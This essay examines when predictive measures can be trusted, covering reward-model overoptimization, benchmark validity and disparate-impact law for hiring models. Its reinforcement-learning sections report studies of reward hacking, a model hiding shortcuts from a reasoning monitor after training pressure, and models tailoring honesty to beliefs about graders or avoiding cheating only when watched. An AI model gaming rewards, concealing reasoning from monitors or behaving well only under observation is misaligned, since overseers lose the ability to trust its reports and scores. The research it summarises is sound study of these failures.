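Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀, equal to Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1 for a single question. The derivation of the bound splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. We can't tell from the reference policy how the remainder will behave under a new policy, but χ² limits how much the remainder can grow.

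With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy at χ² = 1 must gain at least half a standard deviation in true reward. At χ² = 4, the same proxy gain could come with a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation in true reward. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a developer who reports it without χ² hasn't given readers enough information to calculate the bound.

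The choice of distance matters too. In the example with scores above a million, KL is about 0.00015 but χ² is about 100, because χ² grows much faster when a very rare answer becomes more common. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting χ² instead of KL. For tasks with many steps, they also compare how often the two policies reach each situation, since a small change in one action can lead to entirely new situations.

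### What each remedy assumes

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimization by adding a KL penalty to the training objective. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, the policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the policy before this training and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This assumes that the reward model is reliable near π_ref and that a small KL divergence keeps the policy in that region. Heavy-tailed errors violate the assumption. A cap on the reward would rule out the extreme scores in the earlier example, though the policy could still exploit smaller errors.

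Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold reward with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Early stopping is simpler, but the developer has to know when to stop. The proxy score can't show this, because it keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. Somebody has to judge the policy's answers another way during training, for example by having experts check a random sample every few hundred steps.

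Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. A developer therefore can't take a safe distance from one method and apply it to the other, because it could be much too strict or too loose.

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, perhaps by taking the lowest. Ensembles work better when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10 per cent chance of overrating a bad answer. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate about one bad answer in 100,000. But if all five learned from raters who liked flattery, they may all overrate a flattering answer, and taking the lowest score will do little to correct the error. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry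 over to human raters.

Fresh labels address the change in distribution more directly. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks people to compare its new answers, retrains the reward model on those comparisons and continues. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round simply add up, dividing the training into k equal rounds changes the curve to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

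In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. New labels also don't reduce the errors that α reflects, such as ordinary noise. Using them also assumes that raters can judge the new answers. If users like flattery, as they seem to have with GPT-4o, asking them more often gives the reward model more evidence that flattery is good.

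### When the proxy rises and the answers get worse

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to sound like a lawyer. The reward depended on how many cases the model cited, how much legal jargon it used and how long its responses were, but not on whether they were correct. During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent.

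An accuracy of 7.2 per cent is far worse than guessing because the share of responses with a properly marked answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, but the software cut responses off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or it may have reached the limit before giving one. Among the roughly 35 questions it did answer, it got 65.7 per cent right, compared with 55.6 per cent before training, but this sample is too small to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

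This was a single training run with a crude reward that nobody had shown to predict good legal answers, so it is weak evidence of how an accurate reward model would perform. It is more useful as evidence about safeguards, because a limit on KL divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the damage. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

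Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward already encouraged, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum. The score no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. Checking whether the response contained an answer exposed the problem immediately.

Google's developers had a similar problem with a model's written reasoning, which they can read for signs that the model is taking shortcuts to a high reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on both this reasoning and the model's solutions. Shortcut-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but shortcut-related features became 26 per cent more common in the solutions.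 The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The run was small and not part of any product. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the decline. A monitor that counted only open discussion of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. Written reasoning is useful evidence about a policy partly because training does not target it, and training on it makes it another proxy.

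These cases bear on the use premise, which requires a prediction to stay informative when developers train a system against it. The harder they optimize, the more evidence they need besides accuracy. If they only choose the best of four answers, it may be nearly enough to show that the proxy ranks the language model's own answers well, since selection can't make any flaw more than four times as common as it was before. For a long reinforcement learning run, they also need new judgments of the answers the policy gives late in training, and checks on qualities that the reward leaves out. A developer who used those checks to choose among hundreds of trained policies would be optimizing against them too, and would need other checks.

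Even an independent check can mislead if the model behaves differently when it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to please their graders. This is hard to tell from behavior alone, because a model aimed at helping the user and one aimed at pleasing the grader act alike whenever the same answer serves both goals. The study therefore put the two goals in conflict.

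They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that users or developers prefer its opposite. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies use the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it.

If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by the invented preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the users' or developers' preferences instead of the grader's would have a negative gap.

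The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed small. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

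Preferences about coding style matter little in themselves, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The late-training version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing by any means, while the early version's depended on this much less. The results show that a high score for honesty could partly reflect a model's beliefs about the test. They come from unfinished versions of one model, OpenAI's o3, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

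Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more common. Most arguments about these pressures have so far been qualitative. Measuring them could help developers find and change what makes a model seek reward, instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a new report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers may have found better rewards or better ways to catch cheating, but the models could also be avoiding cheating only when they expect somebody to check. A test that changes what a model believes about its grader would help distinguish these explanations.

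## Benchmarks: what a high score supports

Buyers and regulators seldom see how a developer trained a model, but they do see its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks that researchers use to represent an ability. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must pass two sets of tests, one to check that the problem is gone and one to check that everything else still works.

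Imagine that a model resolves 60 per cent of these issues. A manager concludes that it is good at software engineering and lets it fix bugs in the company's own programs. The manager has reasoned in two steps:

does well on test T → has ability A → can be relied on for task B.

The step from T to A is wrong if the model memorised the published fixes, or if the tests let bad patches through. The step from A to B can be wrong even if the model is good at fixing well-described bugs, because the company's bug reports may be vague. In the argument from accuracy, the first step depends on the target premise and the second on the use premise.

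The first step is hardest to defend when A is very broad. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general intelligence, such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After touring its rooms, the visitor finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Adding rooms would not make the museum complete, because nobody has defined the whole that the exhibits are supposed to represent. The tasks in "general" benchmarks are likewise mostly ones that researchers already had.

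### From an idea to a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from the social sciences that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. For SWE-bench Verified, the term is "software engineering", which includes fixing bugs, designing programs and writing code that colleagues can understand. The systematized concept is an explicit definition in terms of things people can observe, such as the share of reported issues that a model resolves without breaking anything else. The instrument is whatever produces the scores, in this case the issues, the old code, the tests and the rule that a patch must pass every test. The measurement is the resulting number, 60 per cent.

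The levels help sort out disagreements. A programmer who objects that an unreadable fix does not resolve an issue is disputing the definition. One who finds that a patch passed the tests but left the bug in place may accept the definition and dispute only the instrument. Better tests would satisfy the second programmer but not the first. People who know nothing about machine learning can join the dispute over the definition, if somebody has written one down.

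Benchmark designers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of mathematical reasoning. The MATH benchmark's designers describe it in terms of "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's designers refer to AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. Neither description specifies whether a model must reason correctly or only reach the right answer. Earlier research also found that scores on some maths tests rise with the frequency of particular numbers in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

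### What 445 benchmark papers reported

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such gaps are. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then removed papers that were not about what models can do, that tested no language models, or that needed audio or other unsuitable inputs, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that met these criteria and introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

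One expert read each paper and answered questions about the ability it claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. A second expert sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked the result. The team repeated the review for 46 papers. Agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 21.8 per cent did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness". Only about 41 per cent of all the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept. A contested definition is much less of a problem than a missing one, because readers can still see what the score refers to.

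Designers often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3 per cent of papers they used only readily available data, and in another 27.0 per cent they used some. Existing exams can have hidden peculiarities. The AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

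Only 16.0 per cent of papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a model that scores 83 may be no better. The margin of error matters more as the top models' scores get closer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had largely lost the ability to distinguish between the best models.

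Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) gave some evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. A benchmark may still be valid if its paper gives no such evidence, but a reader who wants to rely on the score then needs evidence from another source. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues used these findings to draw up an eight-part checklist, which they tried out on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems.

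| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Names informal reasoning and basic arithmetic, but does not separate reading from logic |
| Measure only that ability | Also needs calculation; the designers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative tasks | Writers worked from varied prompts, but did not include reworded versions of questions |
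| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs a reserve of unpublished questions; models do much worse on new, similar ones |
| Compare models statistically | Reports several runs and how much they varied |
| Analyse errors | No analysis, though later researchers did one |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explains how it improves on older maths sets, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning |

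They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school maths questions, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

### When prediction is enough

A practical developer might object that benchmarks "kind of work", in Wallach and colleagues' words, so there is no need to agree on what reasoning is. Wallach and colleagues reply that working roughly is no longer good enough when so many people use these systems. But whether it is good enough depends on how well a benchmark works for a given purpose, which researchers can measure.

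Criterion validity is enough to support some claims. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a model that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. If Olympiad scores reliably predict how well models answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, a teacher can use the scores to predict those results, whether they reflect mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition. But that correlation is not enough to show that the model reasons like a human expert.

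Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim and ask what evidence it needs. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model can answer other questions of this kind, a developer has to show that GPQA covers the subjects properly and that the result holds under other conditions. To claim that a high scorer would also pass a doctoral exam, the developer needs evidence that GPQA scores correlate with exam results. A claim about scientific reasoning in general needs the full range of evidence for construct validity, so a benchmark may support the first claim without supporting this one.

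*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reply. Developers often judge a model's abilities in a smaller language by translating MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The researchers ran 29 models on machine-translated versions in five Nordic and Baltic languages and on tests written in those languages, making seven comparisons. Because strong models tend to do well on everything, they also checked whether the translated score improved predictions after accounting for a model's size and its skill in the language.

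The translated MMLU score clearly added predictive information in four of the seven comparisons. It added the most on a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, where it explained another 12.8 per cent of the variation between models. On questions about Swedish people and events, it added nothing distinguishable from chance, though those questions also required written answers, which may partly explain the result. A Swedish school could reasonably use translated MMLU to shortlist models for exam revision, but a Swedish newspaper choosing a fact-checker would need another test.

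### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Often nobody has recorded how models perform on the real task. Researchers can still look for patterns among many benchmarks, as psychologists do with questionnaires. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains the usual approach, a latent-factor model:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L gives the weight of each ability in each benchmark, and e is error. If two maths benchmarks both depend heavily on one ability and a history quiz hardly depends on it, that is evidence that the maths benchmarks measure something in common that is specific to maths.

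Language models differ from people in that larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a latent-factor model to 591 language models, a single general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores. In a smaller study by Burnell and colleagues, the most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so such a factor may be little more than an indirect measure of size.

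A made-up case shows how size can hide a real ability. Say that two maths benchmarks and a history quiz each correlate at 0.90 with size. Size alone would make any two of them correlate at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. If the maths benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other, they look hardly more alike than maths and history. Among models of equal size, however, the correlation between the maths benchmarks is

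(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.21,

while the correlation between maths and history is zero.

In Kearns's own model, an AI system's size can affect its abilities, which in turn affect its scores, and each score can include measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, this model fits better for its complexity than the ordinary latent-factor model and has no dominant factor that stands in for size. It also predicts scores on held-out benchmarks better than a rival method that ignores measurement error.

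This helps with the step from T to A by making it more reasonable to talk about abilities. But the outcomes it predicts are other benchmark scores. If most coding benchmarks accept any patch that passes automatic tests, the estimated coding ability will include skill at passing those tests, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not remove it.

### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares benchmark success with reviews by maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. These reviews are a much closer measure of usable work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted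 years ago. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so a rejection does not always mean that a patch is bad. METR allowed for this by treating 68 per cent as full marks, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would get 50 per cent. With this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still on average 24.2 points lower than their benchmark scores, and roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

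The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed faults they were meant to catch. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Stricter tests of the program's behaviour would not catch these problems, because the benchmark's definition of a resolved issue does not include readable code.

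Gains in benchmark score also did not consistently match improvements in the patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of issues on which a patch passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then passed on only three more issues, but its code quality was clearly better. With so few issues, some of this may be chance. METR's estimate that acceptance improved more slowly than scores is also weak, because the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

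So SWE-bench Verified predicts usable work to some extent, but a score of 60 per cent did not mean that 60 per cent of a model's patches were ready to use. This should concern a manager who plans to use patches unchecked, though it might not matter if programmers check every one. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to current models.

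OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the benchmark.

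The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail, while others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named lax testing as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, which leaves 24.7 per cent with faults that would tend to make a correct solution fail. A model that failed those tasks and passed all the others would score 75.3 per cent. The model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required.

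But the broken tasks cannot explain the whole 57-point rise. Even if all of them went from fail to pass, they would account for only 34 points, so at least 23 came from tasks that the engineers did not judge broken. That is good evidence of large progress on tasks of this kind, though it does not show how many of the patches a maintainer would accept.

### Who chooses what to measure

Even a valid benchmark can do harm through what it encourages developers to build. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that choosing what to benchmark is an exercise of power. High scores bring prestige, customers and trust, so developers work on whatever the popular benchmarks reward. If those benchmarks cover mainly Western knowledge, paying to collect data from elsewhere won't raise a company's score. Kraft also co-wrote an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that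 several had too many questions about men and Western places, and that the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions.

Branford and Kraft describe the results using four of the political theorist Iris Marion Young's "faces of oppression". They call it exploitation that many researchers work to raise public scores while a few rich companies collect most of the benefit. Groups without the computing power to compete, or who work on less common languages, are marginalised. Users are powerless because they have to trust rankings they cannot check, and so are the many researchers who chase targets they did not set. One culture's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everybody, which Young calls cultural imperialism. Most of the people involved mean well, but Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable because the largest companies could change the system and have not.

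They argue that although anyone can publish a benchmark, few people can get others to adopt one, and only well-funded laboratories can turn the resulting improvements into widely used products. They also argue that advanced research looks inherently expensive because current benchmarks define progress so narrowly.

They are right that the choice of test is not neutral, even when the test is well validated. A perfect measure of English comprehension would still draw effort towards English. Their example of FrontierMath is also troubling. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and then used it to advertise its o3 model. By their account, it had agreed with Epoch AI, which built the test, to keep the partnership quiet until o3 was announced. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not show that the score was false, but buyers had a right to know about the arrangement.

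Other parts of the argument are weaker. Branford and Kraft call many benchmarks "largely useless" partly because nearly half of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues offered no evidence of validity, but missing evidence is a reason to look for it. They also do not measure how much money or attention would move if the popular benchmarks changed, and they give too little weight to what public tests let outsiders do. A small laboratory can use a public benchmark to show that its model matches a famous one, and METR could check the companies' models against maintainers' judgement because the issues and patches were available.

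As a remedy, they propose evaluation that is local, specific to a use and repeated over time, with the people affected helping to decide what counts as good. This would help with the step from A to B, because it tests a system on the work it will do. It would also cost more than a shared benchmark, and large companies could pay for it most easily. Their request that regulators provide the places and infrastructure is therefore essential, since the groups they want to help might otherwise be unable to afford to take part.

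## Business necessity: when the law accepts a predictive test

An American employer may have to defend a hiring test in court if the test rejects one racial group much more often than another, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Judges and regulators have therefore spent more than fifty years working out what a test must predict, and how well, before an employer may rely on it.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group caused by a rule that does not mention the group. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991.

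### How a claim proceeds

Suppose a warehouse gives a written test to 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and 60 of the white applicants and 36 of the Black applicants pass. The ratio of the pass rates is

0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

Federal agencies have long treated a ratio of pass rates below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of disparate impact. This is a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. If only six of ten white applicants and four of ten Black applicants passed, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 0.83.

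The rejected applicants must first show that a particular practice, here the test, caused the disparity. The warehouse must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would work as well with less disparate impact. For example, the warehouse might find equally good workers at the same cost by using an hour of trial packing, which 60 white and 51 Black applicants would pass, a ratio of 0.85.

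The employer's defence covers the accuracy and target premises, and the search for an alternative covers much of the comparison premise. But courts do not usually consider whether the test's benefits justify the remaining harm. If no alternative works as well, a job-related test can be lawful even if it excludes a great many people.

### What counts as success on the job

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer had never studied whether its job requirements predicted good work. Duke Power had long confined Black workers at a North Carolina power plant to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the operating departments. Since 1955 the company had required new employees outside the labour department to have a high-school diploma. When Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company added general tests of intelligence and mechanical comprehension.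 Earlier employees who had met neither the diploma nor the test requirement continued to do their jobs well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

The Albemarle Paper Company, which also gave general ability tests, did have a measure of job performance. Shortly before its trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study for the company's staff to carry out. Supervisors compared workers in pairs and chose the one who did the job better. The test scores correlated with these choices in some groups of jobs but not in others.

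In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected the company's study of its hiring tests. Nobody had told the supervisors who rated the workers what doing a job better meant, so one might have favoured speed and another obedience. The study also covered experienced white workers, many near the top of their line of work, while the company gave the tests to young, inexperienced applicants, many of whom were not white. A model trained on performance reviews can have both faults, however accurately it predicts held-out reviews.

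A year later, the Court accepted a target that was also not a direct measure of job performance. The police department in Washington, DC, gave applicants a test of verbal ability, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The scores predicted results in the police training course, but nobody had shown that they predicted good police work. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) is famous for holding that a disparate impact alone does not violate the Constitution. The Court also held, under employment statutes, that the link with training results was enough to validate the test.

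Justice Brennan dissented because both the entrance test and the course relied on written exams. People with good verbal skills would do well on both, so the correlation might show nothing about the skills police officers need. The majority's target is still easier to defend than Albemarle's, since a recruit has to get through training to become an officer. This requirement justifies screening out people who would fail the course, but not treating a higher mark as a sign of a better officer.

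Even a good target does not determine where to set the pass mark. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. In the years at issue in *Lanning v. SEPTA*, almost 60 per cent of the men passed, compared with 12 per cent of the women. The employer argued that fitter officers did better work. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that a cut-off with such unequal results had to reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. The employer won in 2002, when the same court accepted evidence that people who failed the run met certain physical standards of the job only 5 to 20 per cent of the time, while those who passed met them 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Other courts have not always applied such a strict standard.

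### What a validation study has to show

In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines allow employers to validate a test in three ways.

Criterion validity requires data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, performance on important parts of the job. Content validity requires the test to be a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. Construct validity requires evidence that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. Psychologists now prefer a broader use of that term.

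A model that scores résumés usually needs a criterion study because applicants are not doing a sample of the work. Under the Guidelines, an employer also cannot defend a test of a general trait, such as intelligence or leadership, on content validity alone. Construct validation requires criterion evidence too, to show that the trait is associated with good performance.

For a criterion study, the employer first analyses the job and chooses measures of important behaviour or results, such as error rates or output. It must check these measures for anything that would unfairly change one group's scores. Supervisors' ratings are acceptable if the employer develops them carefully. Training results are acceptable if the training matches the job's important work or success in training correlates with success in the job. The people studied should resemble the usual applicants. Where feasible, the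 employer should also check whether one group scores lower on the test without doing worse at work.

The correlation between score and performance must normally be significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a relationship this strong would appear by chance no more than one time in twenty. With n people, the smallest correlation that passes is roughly

1.96 / √n.

The smallest statistically significant correlation is about 0.20 for 100 workers but only 0.02 for 10,000. A score with a correlation of 0.02 explains 0.04 per cent of the variation in performance, so significance alone is a poor standard for a company with millions of records. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they subject a test to close review if it has a large adverse impact and a low correlation based on a large sample.

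The study also depends heavily on how it measures performance. If supervisors underrate the same group that the test underrates, their ratings will agree with the test scores and the test will look fair. The Guidelines therefore treat bias in the performance measure as a particular concern when measured performance differs between groups.

Critics find the rules far too burdensome. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, counts 34 essential items of documentation for criterion validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. One item it cites as excessive is a full description of the criteria and how the employer observed and recorded them. Such a description may be tedious to write, but it is the information that was missing in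 *Albemarle*.

### Whether a correlation is enough

Machine learning makes criterion studies much easier to pass, since developers build a model by searching for whatever predicts the recorded outcome. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe many ways such models can disadvantage protected groups, including through the choice of target and the use of biased labels. They still expect most models that predict accurately to survive a Title VII claim. Once a court accepts the target as job related, an employer can defend the model largely by showing that it predicts the target well, which they consider a weakness of the law.

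Suppose a call centre predicts which applicants will stay for a year and finds that people who live nearby stay longer. Retention matters to the business, and the correlation may be real. But in a segregated city, preferring people who live nearby could exclude most Black applicants. On Barocas and Selbst's reading of the law, the employer would probably meet its burden of showing business necessity, and the applicants would then have to find a less discriminatory way to select employees.

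Pauline Kim argues in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a correlation should not be enough to justify a data-mined model. When an ordinary test predicts performance, that is some evidence for the theory behind it. A data-mined model has no prior theory, and its developers chose it because it fitted the data, so the fit provides little further evidence. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that errors or bias in the data do not explain its predictions.

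Testing on new data addresses part of this worry. If a developer tests 1,000 features unrelated to performance, about 50 will pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance, but few of those will also predict performance in new data. Such testing does not address Kim's objection about bias, because new reviews can share the bias of the old ones.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, takes the form of an opinion by a fictional court. The court holds that an employer whose model has a disparate impact must explain why the model's scores correlate with job performance. Without an explanation, nobody can rule out that the model is inferring applicants' race from other details and using it to predict performance. Because the employer chose the model, it should lose the case if it cannot explain the correlation.

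An explanation can also help an employer foresee when a correlation will end. If nearby workers stay longer because long commutes are tiring, distance should matter less once staff can work from home. But explanations are easy to invent afterwards, and a court could reward the employer with the best story. Some medical treatments also work reliably even though nobody fully understands why. Kim's requirement seems easier to apply because outsiders can check the evidence, such as how the employer collected its data and whether another measure of performance gives the same result.

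The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) briefly took a position much closer to the argument from accuracy. In 2019 it proposed protecting landlords and lenders whose models predicted risk without using close substitutes for protected traits. Its final rule in 2020 replaced that defence with another for predictive models. A lender accused of rejecting too many Black applicants could reply that its approved Black borrowers defaulted at least as often as similar white borrowers. HUD reasoned that if the lender had held Black applicants to an unnecessarily strict standard, those it approved would default less often.

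This comparison can miss a double standard. Imagine that a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 10 per cent, but Black applicants only up to 5 per cent. It lends to 100 people in each group:

| Borrowers | Number at 2% risk | Number at the group's limit | Expected defaults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 80 | 20 at 10% | 3.6 |
| Black | 40 | 60 at 5% | 3.8 |

The approved Black borrowers default slightly more often on average, even though the lender held Black applicants to a stricter limit. If the two groups count as similar, the lender would pass HUD's comparison. To find the double standard, an auditor would have to compare the riskiest applicants the lender approved from each group.

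A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule the day before it was to take effect, and HUD restored its earlier standard in 2023. Federal policy has since moved against disparate impact claims altogether. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow them. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its own disparate impact rules. Housing claims do not depend on those rules alone, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims.

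### Equally accurate models with different effects

Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that this changes the last step of a disparate impact claim, because an employer can seldom say that its model was the only one that would do the job. They want the law to require a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model.

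Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 jobs, and 50 people in each group would do the work well.

| | Men selected | Of whom would do well | Women selected | Of whom would do well | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 60 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 0.67 |
| Second model | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 1.00 |

Each model finds 80 good workers and makes 40 mistakes, counting both the unsuitable people it selects and the good ones it rejects. An employer that looked only at overall accuracy might choose the first model without learning about the second.

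Accuracy limits how far such models can differ. Within a group,

selection rate = share who would do well + share wrongly selected − share wrongly rejected.

If two groups are the same size and the overall error rate is e, the gap between their selection rates can therefore differ from the gap between their success rates by at most 2e. The maximum difference is 40 percentage points when the error rate is 20 per cent, and 4 points when it is 2 per cent.

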